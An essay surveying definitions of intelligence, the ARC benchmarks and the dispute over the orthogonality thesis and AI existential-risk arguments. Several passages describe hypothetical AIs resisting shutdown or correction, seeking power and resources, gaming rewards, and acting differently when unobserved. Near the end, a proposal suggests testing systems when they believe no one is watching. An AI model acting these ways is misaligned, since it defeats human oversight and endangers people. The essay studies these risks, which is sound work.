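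A reader replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". If we say a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we rule out a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Similarly, if we say General Lee won battles because he was intelligent, we rule out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. We can learn more by studying the cheetah's muscles, but calling it fast is already informative.

Another reader thought that XiXiDu had gone too far but had noticed something important, that skill is hard to tell from luck. A general who wins four even battles in a row may be a genius, but one in sixteen ordinary generals would do the same by chance. The first reader calculated that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, the four wins would make skill about 93 per cent likely. The result depends on how common such skill is. If only one general in a hundred had it, and it guaranteed victory, the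 chance that this general had it would be about 14 per cent.

The second reader also suspected that being good at one thing helps less with others than people on the forum assumed. The first reader pointed out that a dog learns nothing from hearing a classic work on war. Humans beat dogs at both chess and submarine warfare without having evolved a separate ability for each, so the first reader argued that some more general ability must explain the difference.

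The comparison with "fast" works because we can time the cheetah on other days and use the result to predict the race. If "intelligent" meant only "good at reaching its goal", using it to explain a machine's success would be circular. The word explains something only if success at some tasks predicts success at others. This is another reason not to call the wand intelligent, since its success at making gold doesn't help us predict how it would do at chess. If a paperclip maximiser had the abilities described, calling it intelligent would help us predict that its plans would be good, but not what they would be for.

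### A simple program with a very fast computer

In another LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that intelligence is very simple, citing AIXI as the example. A sceptic replied that a program for optimising across many domains can be simple, but simple ones hardly deserve to be called intelligent, however much computing power they have. The sceptic also complained that AIXI leaves one of the hardest parts, deciding what to reward, to a human operator. The first participant accused the sceptic of being ready to change the meaning of "simple" to avoid losing the argument. Someone else pointed out that a giant lookup table is simple too, and that most people think it isn't intelligent.

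Agreeing with Block about the lookup table is not by itself a reason to reject AIXI, because the two are simple in different ways. The table retrieves answers that somebody else worked out, while AIXI works out its own from experience. Newell and Simon would have a reason to reject AIXI, because it searches through every possibility.

Elsewhere on the forum, a participant wanted to use "intelligent" for a quality that humans have but chess programs and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, lack. They couldn't say exactly what this quality was, but thought the ability to deal with new information and environments was very important to it. They also thought the right definition depends on what we need it for. Deciding whether an AI is intelligent enough to explore a planet alone calls for a different definition from deciding whether we can trust it with a laser cutter.

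Another participant objected that these were partly questions about safety, since being clever doesn't make a machine share our values, but agreed that an AI was less intelligent if it often caused harm by accident. The first participant answered that a pocket calculator rarely causes harm by accident, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent.

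## Learning, adaptation and flexibility as conditions of intelligence, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers defended a view close to that of the LessWrong participant who stressed the ability to deal with new information. They argued that a machine that reaches its goals very reliably may still lack intelligence, because intelligence requires learning from experience or coping with the unexpected.

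### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. The system has limited memory and speed. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has a time limit, so a correct answer may come too late to be useful. The tasks can also be of any kind, including ones the system has never learned to do.

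"Insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator's memory is limited, but it is sufficient for every sum the calculator accepts. An adult who must choose a child's school by Friday has insufficient time and information, because they can't read everything relevant or wait to see how the child turns out.

Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future, and dividing limited resources among more tasks than one can finish. An attempt to adapt counts even if it fails. Someone who studies a market for years and then loses money in an unforeseeable crash has still adapted, because their decisions made sense on the evidence they had. Adaptation also takes place within a single lifetime, which excludes natural selection.

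Wang says that the shortage of knowledge and resources exists when a system starts work, before it has a procedure for solving the problem. This is his reply to the possible objection that a system that solves a problem must have had enough of both.

On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Wang argues that intelligence has the advantage when conditions change, but not too quickly. In a stable environment, a system with fixed abilities is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, neither kind of system works.

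Wang uses Carnap's criteria to compare this definition with its alternatives, which differ in how a machine must resemble a person. Some researchers want it to have the same structure as a brain. Wang thinks this is too specific to humans to capture the general concept of intelligence, just as "to fly like a bird" is narrower than "to fly". Requiring human behaviour has the same fault, since an intelligent alien would probably fail Turing's test.

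Other researchers define intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. This matches one everyday use of the word, but people don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility. It is also hard to say which problems count. If all problems count, AI is the same as computing. If the definition covers only problems that humans alone can solve, a problem stops counting as soon as a machine solves it. Textbooks often divide intelligence into functions such as learning, planning and perceiving. Wang grants that this approach can be exact and useful, but complains that researchers define the functions separately and then struggle to fit them together.

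Like Legg and Hutter, Wang prefers to look for a general principle. Their definition does well on exactness and simplicity but, Wang thinks, less well on similarity and fruitfulness. AIXI meets part of Wang's definition because it has to learn about its environment. It fails the rest because, with unlimited computing power, it never has to decide what to ignore.

Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This seems to be a mistake. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the rule that governs the environment stays the same, but what happens next can depend on everything the agent has done. If the agent destroys a bridge, for example, the bridge can stay destroyed.

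In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's paper, including Richard Sutton's defence of McCarthy's definition. McCarthy's definition refers to achieving goals but not to limits on knowledge or time, so it gives no reason to exclude AIXI. Choosing between his definition and Wang's depends partly on what the definition is for. Wang's gives more guidance to an engineer building a system on a real computer, but it is less useful for describing the best performance any agent could achieve.

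### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Wang advises against using human IQ tests to measure computer intelligence. People start life with fairly similar abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. But a program built or trained to pass the test may be unable to learn anything else.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, similarly argues that developers can raise a system's score on any test of skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces to carry out a task. The skill program is fixed once produced. Even if it plays chess brilliantly, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the process that created it.

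Chollet measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skill. For one task and one course of training, the central part of the measure is:

Efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

All three quantities refer to the solution, which is the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Its length in bits is its Kolmogorov complexity.

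- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already has before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, divided by the length of the solution. If the system fails to take something in, the same information counts again the next time it appears.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing when we combine what the system started with and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. Chollet's prose describes it as the share that the training program explains, but the formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.

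The full measure combines the results for different courses of training, weighting each by its probability. It also accounts for the skill level required and the value somebody places on each task, then averages over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. A system's score can therefore change with the scope, which somebody has to choose, like the reference machine for Legg and Hutter's formula.

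A pocket calculator scores zero for addition. It has the whole solution from the start, so nothing remains for it to work out.

Chollet compares a learner that needs 10 steps with one that needs 100. Suppose, for illustration, that the solution to a new game is 1,000 bits long and both learners start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2. Each lesson contains 80 new bits. The quick learner learns each lesson the first time, while the slow learner has to see it ten times before learning any of it. Suppose also that the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, so a good learner has to notice clues that the shortest program fitting the examples does not use.

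| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 10 | 100 |
| Information received | 800 bits | 8,000 bits |
| Experience | 0.8 | 8 |
| Efficiency | 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 8) = 0.061 |
| Final skill | Plays the game well enough | The same |

The quick learner's score is about eight times as high, although both could end up with the same skill program, in which case nobody could tell them apart by watching them play.

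Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills captures something that matters when people compare students, but the everyday word covers more. A retired scientist who now learns slowly may still reason very well about a subject she has studied for fifty years, and most people would call her intelligent. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to this efficiency but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

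### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's formula is uncomputable, like Legg and Hutter's, so Chollet also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same rule. For example, the second grid in each pair might be the first with its enclosed spaces filled in. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to require only knowledge that young children have, such as basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes. The aim was to give every solver roughly the same priors and very little experience of each rule, so that differences in score would reflect differences in learning.

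AI systems have now largely solved the first two versions of ARC-AGI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of that year's contest on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

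The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that scorers divide the number of actions a person needed for each level by the number the machine needed, and square the result. The human number comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If the person needed 10 actions and the machine needed 100, the machine scores 1 per cent. This is closer to Chollet's formula than a count of correct answers is, because a player learns about the game by acting in it. Time spent thinking between actions does not lower the machine's score.

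When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter from its provider.

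The rapid rise alone doesn't show how much of the skill the models acquired during the test and how much their developers had supplied beforehand. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 per cent on one familiar game with the help of software that people had written for it, and 0 on an unfamiliar game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a separate private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. That pattern would fit training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove that it happened.

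A low score can also mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that scored 7.8 per cent when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to all users and had not been designed for the test. This seems right, since a person who forgot every thought after each move would also learn slowly, but it means the score measures the model together with its memory.

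A system might also find a rule for one puzzle but be unable to use it in others. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a system that solves an original ARC puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related ones.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and presented this as support for Chollet's approach. But it measured efficiency as performance relative to running cost, while Chollet's formula is based on amounts of information. A model could solve puzzles cheaply because its developers had already spent heavily on training it on similar ones.

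### Intelligence between cognition and rationality

Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, looks for a description of intelligence that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers could share. The description shouldn't favour humans over other species, living things over machines, or one internal mechanism over another. It should also help scientists explain something their other concepts don't, and stay fairly close to how they already use the word.

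Coelho Mollo found the same few features in many existing definitions and translated them into terms of behaviour. An intelligent system often enough behaves in ways that are:

- general, meaning suitable in many different circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that they change suitably when circumstances are new, different or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning suitable for goals that the system plausibly has;
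- adaptive, meaning that they change suitably because of the system's past dealings with the world.

Flexible behaviour, which responds to current conditions, is easy to confuse with adaptive behaviour, which changes with experience. A driver who slows down on ice is being flexible. If she slows down at a bend because she skidded there last week, she is being adaptive.

Coelho Mollo treats these more like symptoms than necessary and sufficient conditions. Block's paralysed person may show none of them, but we have other evidence about people's intelligence. "Often enough" is deliberately vague, but one or two lucky successes would not be enough, nor would success at a single kind of task, such as recognising objects in pictures.

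Coelho Mollo replies to Block that a working description of intelligence can fail for an impossible lookup table, as long as it works for real systems and realistic future ones. This reply depends on the concept of intelligence being useful, which Coelho Mollo tries to show by separating it from two neighbouring concepts.

Cognition covers the internal processes that help guide behaviour, including perception, memory, habits and simple forms of learning. Many of these are automatic, and on some theories even bacteria have cognition. Rationality means reasoning well, or choosing what is best by some standard. Intelligence requires more than cognition, because an animal can perceive and remember without behaving flexibly. A system can also be rational in one narrow area without being intelligent. Coelho Mollo's examples are Deep Blue and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which make excellent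 choices in their own games.

Some scientists would prefer to say that nearly every living thing is intelligent to some degree. Coelho Mollo answers that calling a bacterium slightly intelligent tells us little more than that it has cognition, and so prefers a threshold, which researchers would set wherever it proved most useful. This argument is a good reason to distinguish intelligence from cognition, but researchers with different purposes could still set different thresholds.

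Coelho Mollo, unlike Block, first identifies intelligent behaviour and then asks what produces it. One possible explanation is that the system stores pieces of information that it can recombine, as a speaker recombines words. Coelho Mollo thinks this may explain the most general and flexible behaviour, but that an animal may need only something simpler, such as an internal map, to find its way around.

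### Is there one thing to define?

Each of these proposals groups several abilities under the word "intelligence". Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, had already questioned whether these abilities belong together even in human beings. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test scores. Many also believe that *g* is a real general ability that causes the pattern.

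Serpico argues that people with the same intelligence test score need not share an underlying feature that explains it, as they would if intelligence had an essence the way gold does. A low score may result from a head injury, poor nutrition, lack of schooling or many genes with small effects, and two people can get the same score by being good at different things. People do share a cause in special cases, such as when their low scores result from phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can damage the developing brain if a child eats a normal diet.

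The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a looser account of natural kinds. The members of a kind need not all share any one property, as long as some mechanism explains why their properties tend to occur together, so a tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger. Serpico applies this account to intelligence, with *g* as the mechanism, and finds it more promising. The account allows people with the same score to have different strengths.

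The correlations between test scores that led psychologists to propose *g* don't show that *g* causes them. Scores might correlate because different tests make overlapping demands, for example. If nothing links the abilities, they are only a convenient list. Serpico quotes a comparison with health, which doctors can assess although there are no genes "for health" and it has no particular location in the body. Serpico concludes that we needn't treat intelligence as a kind, and suggests studying its components, such as working memory.

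This conclusion depends partly on whether *g* is a real cause, which psychologists still dispute. The argument also concerns human test scores, so it doesn't refute definitions chosen for other purposes. Wang and Chollet can define a useful quantity without claiming that it corresponds to a natural kind, and Coelho Mollo explicitly leaves open whether such a kind exists.

The argument weakens some inferences from people to machines. Clever people often both plan well and question their goals, so somebody may expect a machine that plans superbly to question its goals too. That expectation would be reasonable if one underlying ability produced both and the machine had it. But if human abilities tend to occur together only because of how people grow up and live, a machine with a different history could easily have one without the other.

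### A paperclip maximiser that stops learning

Suppose a paperclip maximiser spends ten years learning about factories, governments and computer security, and then copies itself. The original continues to learn. The copy has all the original's skills and plans but can't change them. It still reacts to events, because its plans include instructions for what to do if a mine floods or somebody cuts the power.

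| Proposal | The original, which still learns | The copy, which has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Probably intelligent | Not intelligent, because its abilities are fixed |
| Chollet | Depends on how efficiently it learns | A skill program, and so not intelligent |
| Coelho Mollo | Intelligent | General, flexible and goal-directed, but no longer adaptive |
| Serpico | Has some abilities worth studying separately | Has most of the same abilities, but not learning |

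Wang's definition probably counts the original as intelligent, but this is uncertain because it requires an intelligent system to be open to any task. The maximiser can consider any request, but it will carry out only those that lead to more paperclips. If openness means accepting every request, even the original may fail. Chollet's measure could give the original a low score if the maximiser needed enormous amounts of data to learn what a person learns in an afternoon. Coelho Mollo's description gives no firm answer about the copy, because the features it lists are symptoms of intelligence and the machine showed all of them until recently.

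Suppose that the copy has a plan for everything that happens in the next year, and that the original learns nothing that would change what it does. In the same position, the two machines would take the same actions. They would make the same number of paperclips and do the same harm to anyone in the way, so an outside observer could not tell which one had stopped learning. By Wang's definition, however, the copy stopped being intelligent when it stopped learning.

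If people found a new way to sabotage the factories in the second year, the original might work out a defence while the copy kept using methods that no longer worked. Knowing whether a machine learns would therefore help anyone hoping to stop it, but the copy may already have done so much damage in the first year that the difference no longer matters.

Current language models fall somewhere between the two machines. Developers usually fix the network's settings before release, but a model can still work out a new rule from examples in a conversation, as the ARC puzzles require. It may lose the rule when the conversation ends unless it can save notes.

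Wang also uses the definition to cast doubt on "superintelligence". Wang argues that if intelligence consists of certain principles, and we understand them well enough to build a machine that follows them, we will still be able to understand the machine even if it solves some problems better than we can. But understanding the principles may not be enough to predict what the machine will do. For example, the engineers who built Deep Blue understood how it chose its moves but could not have beaten it at chess.

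None of the proposals requires an intelligent system to question its final goals. Wang's own AI design, NARS, does acquire many of its goals from experience and can revise them. Wang therefore thinks regulators should treat machines whose design fixes their behaviour differently from machines that learn their moral beliefs after they start running. A paperclip maximiser built like NARS might learn to drop its goal of making paperclips, but it could also acquire a worse goal.

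## The charge that the case for AI risk uses two meanings of "intelligence", 2021 onward

Wang, Chollet and Coelho Mollo all define intelligence without mentioning the power to question one's final goals. Adult humans have that power, and two philosophers think this causes trouble for the best-known argument that AI could wipe us out. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

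1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. The idea dates back to at least 1951, when Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed us at all such activities could design even better machines, which would soon leave us far behind. The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The argument needs something like this thesis because a superintelligence that was certain to be ethical would presumably not be a threat.

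Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means one thing in the first and another in the second. If so, the argument is invalid, because its conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both.

### Where the two meanings come from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon take this to mean human intelligence, only more of it, and call it general intelligence. But when Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" for skill in reasoning about means. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence, and say that an agent with only this kind of intelligence would not reflect on the goal it was given.

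General intelligence in this sense is defined from a paradigm case, the adult human. One imagines a more intelligent version that keeps whatever belongs to human intelligence, including the ability to reconsider goals. Instrumental intelligence is defined by a stipulated condition, so anything good at finding means to its goals has it, whatever else it can or can't do.

Müller and Cannon say the argument fails even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence as a part. The orthogonality thesis would then be true only of that part, and the rest of the machine's intelligence might still restrict its goals.

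The charge depends on inferring a lot from Bostrom's definition, which compares a machine's performance with ours and leaves open how the machine works. One reader made this objection when Cannon posted the paper on LessWrong. Another observed that a paperclip maximiser would write an excellent philosophy essay if the essay led to more paperclips. It could therefore outperform every human at the task of ethics without being guided by ethics in what it did. Müller and Cannon's charge also requires a superintelligence to be able, as we are, to change its goals because of what it concludes. The example of an adult human doesn't by itself show that this ability is essential to intelligence.

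### Trying one meaning at a time

If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. They argue that someone raised to count grains of sand could reconsider and do something else with their life, so a far greater intellect should be able to do so too. They say that defending the thesis would require claiming that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, don't reflect on them, never revise them as a result, or revise them but fail to act accordingly. They reply that humans sometimes do reflect, revise their goals and act on the changes.

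That is true, but the thesis is only that more or less any goal is possible at any level of intelligence, so a few agents who abandon the goal of counting sand don't refute it. Human beings are also some evidence for it. As another LessWrong reader pointed out, people have devoted themselves to proving Fermat's last theorem, reaching nirvana and exterminating those they thought inferior.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible but doubt that it would escape our control. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but is not dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to start reasoning about things other than Go.

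The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that does this. Told to maximise its performance, it works out that it would play better with more computing power, reliable electricity and nobody able to switch it off. Müller and Cannon argue that it can reach these conclusions only by stepping outside the "frame" of chess, the range of things it treats as relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a child may decide to lose so that they both enjoy the game.

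Müller and Cannon regard this ability to change frames as an important feature of general intelligence. If a machine can work out that it must stay switched on, they ask, why wouldn't it also work out that it should reflect on its goals? They imagine a greatly improved AlphaGo and find it arbitrary that defenders of the risk argument seem to allow it some thoughts but not others. It can think that it will lose if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

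The line looks less arbitrary if we ask whether each thought would help the machine win. Staying switched on helps it win, while believing that other things matter more than Go usually doesn't. Müller and Cannon's own examples of changing frames also leave the final goal unchanged. The general sacrifices a battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult who loses on purpose already wanted the child to have a good time. These examples support the claim that a dangerous machine would have to consider a wide range of means, but not the claim that it would have to question its ends.

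Müller and Cannon concede that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals, and that engineers might be able to build something in between. This is a large concession because the paperclip maximiser is supposed to be one of these intermediate machines.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since humans can. He also accepts that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would reflect in this way, and suggests that this may depend on its design. He mainly claims that reflection would rarely lead it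 to change its final goals.

He gives the same reason Bostrom had given. A paperclip maximiser would evaluate a switch to preserving ecosystems by its effect on the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its current goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch", rather than simply to maximise paperclips.

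Häggström also describes a case in which the maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its program and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. So a machine can think about goals, compare them and even replace its own, all for the sake of paperclips. Häggström also suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal.

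Häggström's answer to the list of forbidden thoughts distinguishes two senses in which a thought may be "accessible" to a machine: the machine can consider whether it is true, or it can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, but greater intelligence makes some beliefs harder to reach because they are false, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström says that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so it is false for that machine that killing all humans has negative utility when everything else is equal.

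This part of the reply is too quick, since a superintelligence that spoke English would know that people usually mean something else by "negative utility". Häggström does better when he gives the term a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. Suppose it means a fall in the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could agree that killing everyone would have this effect and still do it, because its goal is to win at Go.

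He also suggests that we may be flexible about our goals because we are confused about what we want. He says one of the closest human equivalents to the maximiser's dedication is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin. The addict illustrates single-mindedness, but hardly anyone would choose him as a paradigm case of intelligence.

### What Müller conceded on LessWrong

In the discussion on LessWrong, one reader said that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence could escape our control, while the paper's first premise is that it would. Müller, posting as VCM, confirmed that the paper meant "definitely out of human control". He added that the argument might not require this, but would then take a different form. The weaker premise is easier to defend, and a serious chance of losing control is enough for a risk.

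Another reader thought that Müller and Cannon had confused final goals with intermediate ones. For example, a child who makes paperclips all day may be doing it only to please their parents, and will stop when the parents are no longer watching. Müller replied that he and Cannon had no theory of goals, and wondered whether an agent would need some fixed goals to judge anything. If so, even a mind that reflected constantly would have some goals it never revised, and the orthogonality thesis would be about what those goals could be.

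Another objection was that the thesis concerns an agent's goals and does not limit what the agent can think about. Müller had said that, as he and Cannon interpret it, the thesis rules out even considering whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. That interpretation is hard to find in Bostrom, who explicitly allows for an agent that understands morality but wants something else more.

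Müller suggested one might assume that the results of reflecting on goals are "not random". A reader answered that the results could be far from random and still be bad for humans, for example if reflective machines tended to conclude that humans had enslaved them.

Müller also made a good point against his critics, which was that people who picture AI as instrumentally intelligent tend to imagine themselves inside the machine and ask what they would do if they had its goal. He said they need to explain how the machines that people are actually building would think. He also stressed that he and Cannon claim only to have looked for a sound argument that AI poses an existential risk and failed to find one, and that their paper doesn't deny the risk.

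### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably learn that its goal was wrong and drop it. Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was then slightly circular, because it assumed that a superintelligence could have a stable goal of making paperclips. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) mentions that Parfit and fellow philosopher Peter Singer hoped that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to real moral insight.

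Even a moral superintelligence might kill us. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A machine that accepted this might take our bodies apart and rearrange the matter into something that felt more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that view.

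Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability. Suppose, for illustration, that you give it a 30 per cent chance of being true, and put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if it is false and zero if it is true. Your overall estimate of the risk is then 0.7 × 20 = 14 per cent, so the possibility that intelligence brings goodness lowers the risk but does not remove it.

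Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that the Tall Order is a weaker threat than it seems. The claim that moral knowledge leads to action relies on moral internalism. The strong form of this view is that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it. But a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them.

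A machine might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that the machine wasn't sincere, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting". Internalism gives us no reason to think that great intelligence makes an agent's moral judgements sincere, and we would need such a reason to be reassured.

Surveys of philosophers show how open the question is. Dung reports that in 2020 about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

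Müller and Cannon considered a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation, and thought that anyone whose argument relied on such a machine would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. This seems wrong, because the possibility of such a machine is part of the thesis.

### Does broad intelligence need many values?

Dung says that a successful attack on the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without certain goals. Heylighen (2026) tries to show something close to this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, using the same problem of frames as Müller and Cannon.

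There are far too many possibilities for any agent to examine them all before it acts, as with the conversations in Block's lookup table. Heylighen argues that living things cope because their many values, such as hunger, fear and curiosity, direct their attention to what matters. Language models pick up a similar variety of values from human writing. Heylighen says such a model would never propose using human flesh if it were asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production.

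An AI that cared only about paperclips would lack this guidance. It would have to consider every obstacle to its plans, including rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and every way of dealing with each. Heylighen concludes that it would be overwhelmed long before it became a danger to us.

Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs quick ways of deciding what is relevant, but these needn't include moral values. Noticing locks, alarms and neighbours, without considering every object in the street, helps a burglar commit the burglary. A paperclip maximiser could also learn from human writing what usually matters in running a factory or winning a war. It would need to remove only enough obstacles to succeed, not every possible one.

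Heylighen adds that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could reason well about morality and still pursue some other goal.

Dung finds some evidence for the thesis in reinforcement learning, where programmers train a system by rewarding certain results. Systems trained this way can become excellent at maximising almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle indefinitely because doing so earned points. But these systems are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether programmers could use such a wide variety of rewards to train a machine that handles complicated real-world tasks.

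### Which version of the argument works?

The result depends on what "intelligence" means in each premise. "Broad instrumental intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals in almost any domain, including science, politics and war.

| Meaning in the first premise | Meaning in the second premise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General, including being moved by reflection on goals | Instrumental | Invalid, because the meaning changes |
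| General, including being moved by reflection on goals | The same | Avoids the equivocation, but the second premise is doubtful |
| Instrumental, in a narrow domain | The same | Avoids the equivocation, but the first premise is false, as AlphaGo shows |
| Broad instrumental | The same | Avoids the equivocation, and both premises are open to dispute |

Müller and Cannon are right about the first three rows. The argument in the last row survives their charge because it doesn't depend on whether the machine is intelligent in any richer sense. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) takes superintelligence to include moral reasoning and reflection beyond any human's. Someone who defines the word that way could refuse to call a paperclip maximiser superintelligent, but would still have to ask whether anyone could stop it. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very serious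 damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

The version in the last row still needs more premises, because the claim that a machine could have any goal doesn't show how likely a dangerous goal is or why the machine would resist correction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call Müller and Cannon's paper one of the few rigorous academic criticisms of the case for existential risk. They summarize that case as a longer argument, in which people find it hard to specify what they want and a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources. The machine may also improve itself quickly, resist attempts to correct it, and be too capable for anyone to regain control.

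Other recent accounts also focus more on power and less on intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the argument as a problem of power-seeking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats intelligence as skill at reasoning about means, and adds a separate premise that a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophic for us. Changing the vocabulary doesn't remove every risk of equivocation. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, worries that "goal-directed" may also change its meaning between steps.

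*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the premise about power establishes it in a strong enough form to support the conclusion. This objection is more serious than the charge of equivocation, because using a single definition of intelligence doesn't answer it.

Experiments could help test the premise about goals. Researchers could train similar systems on ordinary and bizarre goals, then compare how well each group handles unfamiliar tasks. Heylighen's view would gain support if the systems with bizarre goals were consistently less capable, while the orthogonality thesis would look stronger for machines of that kind if they did just as well. Asking a system whether paperclips matter would tell us much less, since a maximiser that understood the question would know which answer we wanted. We would learn more from what a system does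 when acting on its stated moral views would mean giving up something it has learned to pursue, and when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

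## The argument from paradigm cases that language models have general intelligence, 2025 and 2026

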